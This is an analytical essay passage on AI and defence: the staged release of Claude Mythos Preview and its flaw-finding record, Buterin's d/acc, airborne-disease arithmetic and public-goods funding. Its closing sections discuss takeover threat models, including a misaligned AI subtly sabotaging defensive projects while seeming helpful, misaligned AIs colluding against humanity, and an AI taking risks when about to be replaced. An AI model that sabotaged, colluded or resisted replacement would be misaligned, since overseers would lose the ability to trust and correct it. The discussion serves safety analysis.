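| Two years of warning, and the same delay | 24 | 19 | 43 | None |

Neither of Toner's methods is enough in this example, unless the warning is very long. With a seven-month lag and no extra delay, the country would have to start work 29 months before the first capable model existed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at hacking. Work on a defence that takes three years to prepare would have had to begin around November 2023, when the best public models were much worse at hacking.

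The year of extra delay would be hard to arrange. The open models that lead these comparisons come from Chinese companies, so caution by American companies would do little to delay them. A longer lag would require China to cooperate or Chinese developers to fall further behind. Toner supports export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, which might help with the latter, although she does not defend them as a way to stop terrorists.

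The calculation also makes the problem look more all-or-nothing than it is. A sensible government would repair the largest or weakest utilities first, and would be much safer after one year than at the start. The shortfall is how long the defence is incomplete and does not give the probability of an attack.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The same day, Willison (2026) noted that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The programme was therefore a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer.

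Project Glasswing's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic said its model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

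Anthropic tested whether its models could turn 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that every attempt started from a crash somebody had already found, that the test left out some of Firefox's protections, and that nobody has independently repeated it. But AISI's tests also showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

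Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would get access. In October the company folded the project into a larger programme with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the small group with the most permissive access, which may test systems such as power grids and flight control, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

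### What the partners found and fixed

CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them were serious or critical. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the true number may be much higher, because the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations.

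The same article reports that just over 9,300 patches (software repairs) have been released so far, about one for every 14 or 15 flaws, though a single patch can repair several. The programme did help defenders, but most of the known flaws were still unrepaired six months after the buffer began.

Progress on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public records up to early November, which listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Those two numbers don't give a fair repair rate, because most findings had not yet reached the public ledger where Anthropic tracks individual flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger contained 5,276 genuine, distinct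 flaws, which gives a repair rate of about 4 percent.

Even that may be slightly low, because Anthropic does not always keep the ledger up to date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September. The trend is still poor, since the ledger showed 202 fixes in September and only 15 more two months later.

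In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws it had found and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

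The model also overrated the danger of the flaws it found. Help Net Security describes eight that Mythos Preview had rated critical, and only one kept that rating after outside review. In several of these cases, the model read the source code correctly but could not determine how people had set up the software or what access an attacker would need first. A company that fixed its flaws in the model's order would have prioritized the wrong ones.

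AI therefore reduced one part of D, the time needed to find flaws, much more than the time needed to confirm and repair them and install the repairs. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before the updated browser reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers within days or weeks, whereas a water utility may take years to install a repair.

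As far as the public record shows, no serious harm had followed by November. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, takes this as a sign that the launch exaggerated the danger. But a successful buffer would also keep the number low, because few attackers had a model that could exploit the rest. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

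### When others caught up

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic alone could no longer decide how long the restriction lasted, but the buffer remained because OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban users, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

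Open models took longer. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes an AISI official who said in June that they were five to seven months behind and warned that they could soon match Mythos Preview. If AISI's later range of four to seven months held, an open equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. AISI cautioned that its range was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat so large a jump.

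They apparently had not done so by the time AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months does not settle whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview.

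The episode supports Toner's view that friction is valuable. Defenders had several months in which the companies controlling the strongest tools could monitor their use, and this required no government licensing. But it depended on one company's choice, and on its rivals also keeping their models closed. The results show that a period of restricted access is worth much less if defenders spend nearly all of it looking for flaws.

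### What to do inside the buffer

A society with a few months to prepare needs a way to choose among possible defences, and Bernardi and her...

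## Defensive acceleration: building protection first

Defences that take years to build are most useful if people start building them before they know which attack is coming. Buterin's d/acc is a plan for doing that. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) let the "d" stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential" (speeding up some technologies more than others). In January 2025 he expanded this to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

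To fit the formula, a technology must shift the offence-defence balance (whether technology favours attackers or defenders) toward defence, and it must protect people without giving more power to a central authority. An open vaccine recipe that any modern hospital can follow meets both conditions. A national camera network might help police find terrorists, but it fails the second condition.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields:

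- **Physical defence.** He thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure compared with missile interceptors, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. He praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine online. One company runs Starlink, though, so it is a better example of defence than of decentralization.
- **Biological defence.** This includes clean indoor air, cheap tests, early detection and vaccines that people can make locally.
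- **Cyber defence.** Here people can easily agree on who the attacker is, as when a thief empties someone's digital wallet.
- **Information defence.** Here they often can't agree. Buterin likes Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

He admits that some technologies are hard to classify. Nuclear weapons favour attackers, for example, while he considers nuclear power neutral. AI makes this harder, because a program that finds software flaws is useful to whoever runs it. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

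Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed d/acc as a synthesis of ideas that people usually set against each other. But he has criticized Bostrom's earlier proposal to put protective technology first, because it assumes that the cure for technology is more technology and it moves power toward people with technical skills. The same criticism applies to d/acc. Buterin's preference for open-source defences partly answers it, since anyone may inspect them, but most people couldn't read the code and would have to trust someone who can.

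### Taking away one element at a time

Buterin's 2025 essay, *d/acc*, explains the formula by asking what goes wrong without each part of it.

Some people want to spread powerful technology widely whether or not it favours defence. A few of them call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin thinks they might prevent a dictatorship by the particular group they fear, but where attacking is easy, they would still face catastrophes and the self-appointed protectors he warns about. He adds that their approach has no good answer to the danger of humanity losing power to AIs.

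Other people want defence but would leave it to a central authority. Buterin's main objection is that the authority may itself cause the disaster, which he illustrates with governments' mistakes during COVID. He also objects to milder forms of central control, such as companies resisting public scrutiny of foods and vaccines. Balvi, an airborne-disease research fund he supports, requires its projects to be open source.

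Most recently, Buterin (2026) criticized what he calls "Plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attributing it to the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would race as far ahead as they could and pause just before AI became dangerously capable. They would then concentrate on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate, though he considers Alexander's motives much better.

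EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports why Buterin opposes relying on a leading company to build powerful AI first. That plan works only if the system can be aligned and the company can keep control of it under great pressure. If several groups adopt the plan, each may see the others' progress as a threat, even though all say they are protecting the public. Buterin would instead spread defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage.

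A supporter of Plan C could reply that defences take time to spread and that a lead provides that time. Project Glasswing is some evidence for this. Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because nobody else had a model as good at hacking. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against a company that hoards its lead than against one that uses it to fix other people's software.

Buterin disagrees with people who want to slow technological progress in general, because he thinks delay does great harm. His 2023 essay includes a chart of life expectancy over the past century in which two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward appear as temporary dips in a long rise. He also thinks a general slowdown is unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as with nuclear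 nonproliferation.

Yet Buterin does want to delay one technology, superintelligence, and he has proposed a way to pause industrial AI computing for a year or two. So the "acceleration" in d/acc covers vaccines, secure software and most other useful technology, but not the most dangerous AI. His argument about cheating also counts against a pause, but less against a short one than a permanent one, because cheaters have less time to benefit.

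### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

In spring 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic and helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released the recording on one of its podcasts and reposted it on April 9 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the techno-optimist manifesto that prompted Buterin's 2023 essay.

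According to the summary on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon's side argues for making progress as quickly as possible, while Buterin's side wants to accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. This is the central question, because d/acc would be pointless if nobody could. The founding texts of e/acc describe the growth of civilization as a tendency of physics, which leaves little room for choosing a direction.

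Two months earlier, Buterin had written in a post that developing AGI well means "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration" (quoted in Coinspeaker, *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure*, 2026). He thinks profit-seeking companies will not find that direction by themselves. As evidence, he cites environmental damage. One generation of technology caused smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and people then deliberately developed replacements for it.

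These examples show that people can steer technology. But governments protected the ozone layer through a central rule, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phased out the harmful chemicals. Better products also helped. The damage built up over years, which gave people time to notice it.

Buterin's argument requires only that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, so that air filters and secure software come before the attacks they defend against. It doesn't require control over the overall pace of progress. Governments and charities change the order whenever they pay for a vaccine that no company would have developed. This is harder with general-purpose AI, because each new model improves both attack and defence.

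The two men probably agree on more than their labels suggest. Buterin wrote in 2023 that he often sympathizes with e/acc, for instance when American drug regulators delay treatments that would save lives. He was more uneasy about its enthusiasm for military technology. He argued that trusting such weapons to do good requires believing that the dominant technological power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

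### Mountains, islands and steppes

Buterin favours defence for political reasons as well as for protection. He claims that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects a period of war ending in rule by the strongest where it is hard. His examples are mostly geographical. Mountains helped Switzerland remain democratic and helped people in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, live largely without a state. Islands can trade easily and are hard to invade. He contrasts these places with the open steppes of Eurasia, where armies could ride in from any side.

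There are many counterexamples to Buterin's claim that easy defence favours freedom. The sea protected Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled as hereditary military dictators for more than 250 years. Medieval lords used their castles, which were excellent defences, to dominate the surrounding peasants. Buterin knows this, and says he wants defence like Switzerland's and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". So easy defence protects freedom when ordinary people control it, but otherwise may protect a tyrant. His claim works better as an argument for combining defence with decentralization than as a historical law.

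Buterin has a better argument, which is that good defences reduce how often communities have to decide what to punish. With secure computers, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and with faster vaccines they have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. Buterin thinks decentralized groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to reward, which is one reason they hand decisions about punishment to a central board. He concluded this after many people hated a feature he had suggested for Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects through small donations. The feature let users pay to reduce the money going to a project they considered harmful.

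### An 18-fold cut in disease

Vitalik Buterin gave his most precise estimates in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which engineered pathogens kill nearly everyone. He guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests with immediate results could cut it by a factor of 3 if infected people then stay home, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, perhaps more, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

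Buterin's claim about measles is true only in the upper part of his range. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An outbreak dies out when that number, the reproduction number, falls below 1. A 10-fold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles still spreads. His central figure of 18 leaves it at 0.67 to 1.0, which is just enough. A 20-fold cut, the top of his range, leaves it at 0.6 to 0.9, and measles dies out.

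Reducing transmission still helps when it misses the threshold. In the simplest model of an epidemic, a disease with a reproduction number of 1.2 eventually infects about a third of the population, whereas one at 12 infects practically everybody. The disease at 1.2 also spreads much more slowly, which leaves time to make a vaccine. For measles, the starting number is also lower today because many people are already immune. If half the population were immune, it would be 6 to 9, and a 10-fold cut would bring it below 1. Nobody would be immune to a new engineered pathogen, though it might also be less contagious than measles.

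All of these figures are based on everybody adopting every measure. The table shows the reproduction number that would remain if a given share of indoor spaces had clean air, the same share of infected people learned they were infected and stayed home, and the same share of the population had the immune boost, assuming the gaps fall at random.

| Adoption of each measure | Total cut | Measles, starting at 12 | Measles, starting at 18 | A disease starting at 3 |
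|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.04 |

The least contagious form of measles dies out only if adoption exceeds about 92 percent, and the most contagious form spreads even at 99 percent. For a disease in which each case initially infects three people, adoption slightly above half is enough. The plan is therefore much more promising for moderately contagious diseases than for the most contagious ones.

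Buterin imagines something like this in *d/acc*, where a pandemic arrives in 2042. Heavy air filtering is already in place, and 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay home in response to test results. The disease, which might have been five times worse than COVID, disappears within two months. By his later figures, clean air everywhere and 60 percent of people responding to tests would cut transmission by a factor of about 6.7, enough to stop a disease in which each case infects six others, but not measles.

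Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure prevents infections the others would miss. But clean air probably helps least among people who share a home, and those are the people an infected person exposes by staying home, so the real reduction could be less than 18-fold. It could also be larger with better technology, as Buterin expects. He offers these factors as rough guesses and says they are far from the best possible.

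Buterin concedes that such measures would be hard to deploy quickly today, but argues that defenders would share in the rapid progress *AI 2027* describes. This is a fair reply to that scenario. The argument helps less if AI makes pathogens easier to design several years before robots can refit buildings, because builders and landlords would then have to do the work at their usual pace.

His biological measures also do not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, against which normal immune defences might fail). He thinks neither could give an attacker a sudden, complete victory, but he doesn't work out a defence against either.

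### Does cybersecurity end up favouring defenders?

Buterin calls the "endgame" of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring", whereas many security professionals think the best anyone can do is repair flaws as people find them. He expects attackers to find many flaws in the short run if they alone have superhuman tools. Once everyone has such tools, developers can use them to find and remove flaws in new code before release. People can also isolate programs from one another, so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest, and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

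His evidence is thin. It includes a chart of falling error rates that he made from a survey by an AI research tool, and the chart assumes top-quality security techniques. At most, it describes the best software, so it leaves out the least secure software, which attackers look for.

AISI's 2026 tests found a jump in models' attacking ability and a short lag before open models caught up, which is consistent with Buterin's expectation that the short run will be dangerous. The tests can't settle his claim about the endgame, because they measure only how well a model attacks. Testing that claim would require giving defenders an equally good model and time to make repairs, then measuring how many attacks still worked.

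Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the developer uses a tool to find and fix 950 of them before release. An attacker whose tool finds the same 950 has nothing left to exploit, but one whose tool finds a different 95 percent will discover nearly all of the remaining 50. A better model may also find flaws that the last one missed. The pace that AISI measured therefore makes the endgame harder to reach, because developers would have to check their code again every few months until flaws ran out or models stopped improving.

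Old software is a bigger problem for Buterin's argument, which applies best to new code that developers can check before anybody depends on it. The argument does little to address delays in installing patches at hospitals, factories and water companies, and he doesn't estimate how long the change to safer software would take.

Buterin still expects some flaws to survive. People often struggle to say exactly what they want a program to do, and companies will keep preferring new features to security in noncritical software. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive, but it is often hard to say which systems those are. A hospital whose ventilators run on excellent code will still struggle to treat people if a flaw takes down its appointment system.

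### An AI for each person's protection

In the *AI 2027* scenario, humans could also lose because a persuasive AI talks them out of defending themselves. Buterin's first remedy is a less uniform information world, in which people don't all get their news from the same few platforms. His second is personal defensive AI, which would run on a person's own device, serve that person's interests, and warn them about manipulation. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Similar tools check web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

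In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is far from persuading a whole society to give up its defences, but it undermines the assumption that machines would have to become far more intelligent than people before they could out-argue the best of them.

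Comparing AI with human persuaders doesn't show how people would fare with an AI adviser of their own. Buterin imagines a person facing a superintelligent persuader with help from a "slightly less" superintelligent analyst. The analyst could do well if exposing a bad argument is easier than inventing one. That is plausible for a fake web address or a false rumour, but less so for an appeal that makes only true statements and omits inconvenient facts, because a tool that looks for falsehoods would find none.

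The adviser would also have great influence over its owner. A company that ran millions of these assistants could use them to manipulate people, as Buterin fears a central propagandist would, so he wants them to run locally. But local models are weaker. If they trail the best ones by up to a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a personal defender running on one would too.

Buterin accepts that such protection is unlikely to reach everybody soon. He suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and certain company staff, because their decisions would matter most in a fast crisis and many of them already consult several AIs. This is more practical, but it protects officials before it protects the voters who are supposed to hold them to account.

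### Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody has built it

Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, a question that applies especially to personal defensive AI. The danger was foreseeable, the technology existed, and the people affected were already using chatbots. If protection came late in such an easy case, he has reason to doubt that it will come early for engineered plagues.

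Email has a better record. Spam filters use machine learning to protect billions of people, and email companies pay for them because customers complain daily about spam. But the filters came after the spam, and a society can accept that delay only when it can recover from the harm. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) discusses a May 2026 essay in which Yudkowsky emphasizes the "irretrievability" of developing superintelligence. If he is right, a defence that arrives shortly after the danger would be too late to help.

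Buterin says that the world invests too much in some kinds of technology and too little in others, and that maximizing profit will not correct this, so he does not claim that protection will arrive by itself. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore good evidence against leaving defence to the market, but weaker evidence against d/acc, under which people would deliberately pay for defence. Whether Buterin has a realistic way to raise the money then matters a great deal.

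### Who pays for protection

Protection is often a public good, which means that many people benefit whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a new open method for testing air would cost $1 million to develop and would be worth $2 to each of a million people. It would be worth twice its cost, but no individual would spend more than $2 on it, and everybody could hope that others would pay. People also rarely give anyone credit for preventing a pandemic, because a successful defence leaves little visible evidence.

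Buterin admits that decentralization makes this worse. A company can usually earn money from a product by controlling it, through a patent, a secret formula or a subscription. d/acc tries to remove such points of control, which also removes much of the profit. He notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary.

Everyday usefulness can solve part of the problem. *d/acc* argues that the technologies that help people survive often help them thrive. For instance, households that buy solar panels and batteries to save money also become less dependent on a vulnerable power grid. Clean indoor air could sell the same way to people who want fewer colds. But everyday demand won't pay for a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

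For goods like that, Buterin has worked on several ways of sharing out money without a central planner. In quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, many people make small donations and a common pool adds to them. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one person gives a project $100, the pool adds nothing, but if 100 people give $1 each, the pool adds $9,900 and the project gets $10,000. Money from many people therefore counts for much more than the same amount from one rich person. If the pool is too small to cover these payments, the organizers scale them down.

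Buterin reports a common criticism that the method turns into a popularity contest, in which projects have to campaign and the obscure software that everything else depends on gets nothing. The formula also rewards cheating, because a person can draw a larger sum by splitting $100 among 100 fake accounts than by donating it from one. Organizers therefore have to check that each donor is a different person, which AI makes harder.

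Retroactive funding pays projects after they have proved useful. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lets a small group of expert "badge holders" choose the recipients. Buterin thinks this makes funding less of a popularity contest but favors projects whose staff know the badge holders personally. Retroactive funding is also poorly suited to disaster prevention, because experts can see that software has attracted users but may find it hard to tell which air filter prevented an outbreak.

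His newest method, deep funding, is meant to make the judgements easier. People are bad at judging how much a project is worth to humanity. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Deep funding asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Each juror answers only a few questions, which together map part of how projects depend on one another. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the system combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible. An obscure but essential piece of software should do better here than in quadratic funding, since jurors would see that many successful projects depend on it.

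These methods are for dividing money, but someone still has to supply it, and that supply can be haphazard. Buterin's own biodefence work, through Balvi and a related organisation, CryptoRelief, began in 2021 with what he calls an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, which few other kinds of defence can count on.

Taxes are the usual way to pay for public goods, and d/acc allows for them. Buterin says that Balvi was inspired by the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. Public authorities in cities such as London did much of that work, building sewers and making residents pay for them. Their considerable power over pipes and drains did not let them decide who could study chemistry or start a company. A government could similarly pay for clean air in schools, or for repairs to old software, without deciding who may build AI.

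Buterin worries that central planners fall under the influence of elites and fit their plans too closely to present conditions. A public defence programme would face both risks, and methods like deep funding might help it choose projects more fairly. But his methods have so far mainly served open-source software and cryptocurrency, while cleaning the air of a whole country would require money on the scale of a public works budget. He also proposes making people legally liable for insecure equipment, which would give its owners a reason to pay for protection themselves.

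## Whether decentralization can survive a rogue superintelligence

Clean air and patched software protect people from germs and hackers, but a misaligned superintelligence would be a far stronger opponent than either. Toner leaves this danger out of her case for adaptation buffers because there is no past experience to draw on. She is pessimistic even about misuse if AI advances very fast. She writes that if several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrived within a few years, possibly along with loss of control, "I don't particularly like our chances."

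Buterin thinks decentralized defences might hold even against a misaligned superintelligence, as long as no single AI gets too far ahead of the others.

### Buterin's case against a single dominant AI

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin disputes the last step of the worse ending, in which one AI easily kills everyone. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive as soon as the scenario forecasts and whether it is dangerous by default. He finds the ending inconsistent with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and ageing, and of mind uploading, by 2029. He thinks people with such technology would also have far better defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

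He therefore thinks people can increase or reduce the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else. Even defences that would not win outright might deter an attack by making partial failure likely, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose. This argument is weaker if the AI expects to lose its position anyway, for example because its makers are about to replace it, since it might then accept poor odds.

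Buterin's greatest worry is the common assumption that the only safe path is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and help it win the race. If that system turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the United States slows down at the critical moment so that people can understand the leading AI's reasoning. Buterin points out that even then success is not guaranteed, and humanity's survival would still depend on the alignment of a single mind.

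His own alternative depends on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and the dominant AI does not control all of them.
2. The dominant AI cannot hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them at once.
3. It does not control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

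Buterin is unsure whether the first condition will hold. Some countries have national police forces and others have local ones, and AI may force all of them to rebuild their security from scratch. Governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data company, or they could choose locally developed and open-source technology. He is more confident about the other two conditions because he is optimistic about secure software and personal defensive AI.

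A recent warning bears on the second condition. The newsletter *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that three US government bodies issued a joint statement in late 2026 about advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Cities that run their own defences may still use the same encryption, and a single breakthrough against it could expose all of them together. Buterin's purpose therefore requires defences that are both locally controlled and different from one another, which makes them more expensive and harder to maintain.

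He needs all three conditions to hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of meeting all three would be about 51 percent. They are probably not independent, since an AI that could shape public opinion could also persuade governments to buy their security systems from it.

### Whether anyone capable would be on humanity's side

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. He agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. He also suspected that real events would be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save space.

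Kokotajlo's main objection is that Buterin's second-strongest AI may not want to protect anybody. In the worse ending, nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal. The leading American company wrongly believes it has solved the problem, and its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and failed in the same way. A personal AI that defends its owner against manipulation cannot exist in that world. Some academics or a minor company might eventually build an aligned system of roughly human ability, but he expects it to come too late, and the leading AI might slow the work with regulation and distractions.

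This also answers the charge of inconsistency. On his account, medicine advances quickly because the leading AIs are doing the research. They could use their lead to drive rival companies out of business with better products, or arrange mergers through political manoeuvring. Almost all new technology would then come from two centres of power, one American and one Chinese, whose AIs could make a deal. Curing cancer wouldn't endanger the AIs' plans, so they could do that while neglecting the devices that would protect people from them.

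Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, asked in the comments under Kokotajlo's post how an AI could neglect defence without anyone noticing. He imagined staff who want to survive asking their AI and, separately, human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and they could train it not to.

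Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best ways for the company to prevent concentration of power, he wrote, OpenAI would quite possibly be doing none of them, yet people do not treat this as proof of bad intent. A misaligned AI could likewise run impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup study with Davidson, thought a company has more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted their AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

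Davidson's test is worth running because it takes few resources and could catch a clumsy saboteur. But he doubted that a company in a race would make the effort, and he was unsure how much the test would help. It would also miss subtle sabotage. The commenter Viliam suggested that an AI could design a virus and then make filters that stop every other virus. Such filters would appear on both lists and pass tests with any known virus.

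Kokotajlo accepts that good defences could prevent a sudden, total victory, but surviving an attack is different from winning a war. In his example, even if a superintelligence could not hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

### Six months behind

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome once AI is improving itself quickly. The leading system might find a strategy its pursuers had missed or a way to undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even at that stage. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it, often called the "alignment tax", to set a company back by more than three months, which would put it outside that margin.

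Davidson answered that an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so a six-month lag "seems fine". He concluded from Buterin's view that people should be much happier about a future in which only one company solves alignment, and that they have a reason to oppose merging all the projects into one.

Davidson's reply is convincing for a takeover that depends on building factories and robots, because rivals could see the construction and build their own. It does not cover an AI that wins by hacking or persuasion, which need few new factories. It also does not help if the leader gains control of existing factories by earning the government's trust, as happens in the scenario.

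### Would rogue AIs join forces?

Suppose any leading AI has an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If there are three, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 27 percent. Three AIs are therefore much safer than a single dominant one if one aligned AI can protect everybody, but much more dangerous if one misaligned AI can destroy everybody. Buterin believes that good defences make it more likely that one aligned AI can protect everybody.

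The chances are unlikely to be independent. Abram Demski, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, noted that even hundreds of leading companies would be training their systems with similar methods on similar data. If the three systems were always aligned or misaligned together, the chance that all were misaligned would be 10 percent, the same as for one, and having rivals would add no protection.

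Finnveden also argued that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He liked the idea of different companies supplying AI for different military units, so that no one system commanded the whole army. But he thought that as the AIs became more superhuman, it would become extremely hard to deny them every opportunity to collude.

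A commenter called GideonF answered that a misaligned AI might do better by siding with people. If it helped humanity defeat two other misaligned AIs in return for 80 percent of all future resources, it would get more than a one-third share of a joint conquest. Davidson added that an AI siding with humans could inform on the rest, which every conspirator would have to worry about. Humans can also make promises through courts that they intend to keep, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law.

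Thane Ruthenis, also in the thread, rejected such deals. He argued that people could neither enforce an agreement with a superintelligence nor check whether it meant to comply, and that any tool it gave them for checking would contain a hidden flaw. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but he thought people probably would not make a generous enough offer even if one would prevent a takeover. He also doubted that they could judge between two superintelligences that each accused the other of treachery. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals with one another, while humans might well fail to.

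People have a better chance than Finnveden's first remark suggests because an AI might betray the others and side with humans, especially while AIs still depend on human institutions and cannot easily communicate in secret. But if people survived by giving most of the future to the AI that changed sides, they would still have lost control. Finnveden similarly says that anyone relying on large payments should say so openly, because the payment would itself be a great loss.

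### How a lead grows

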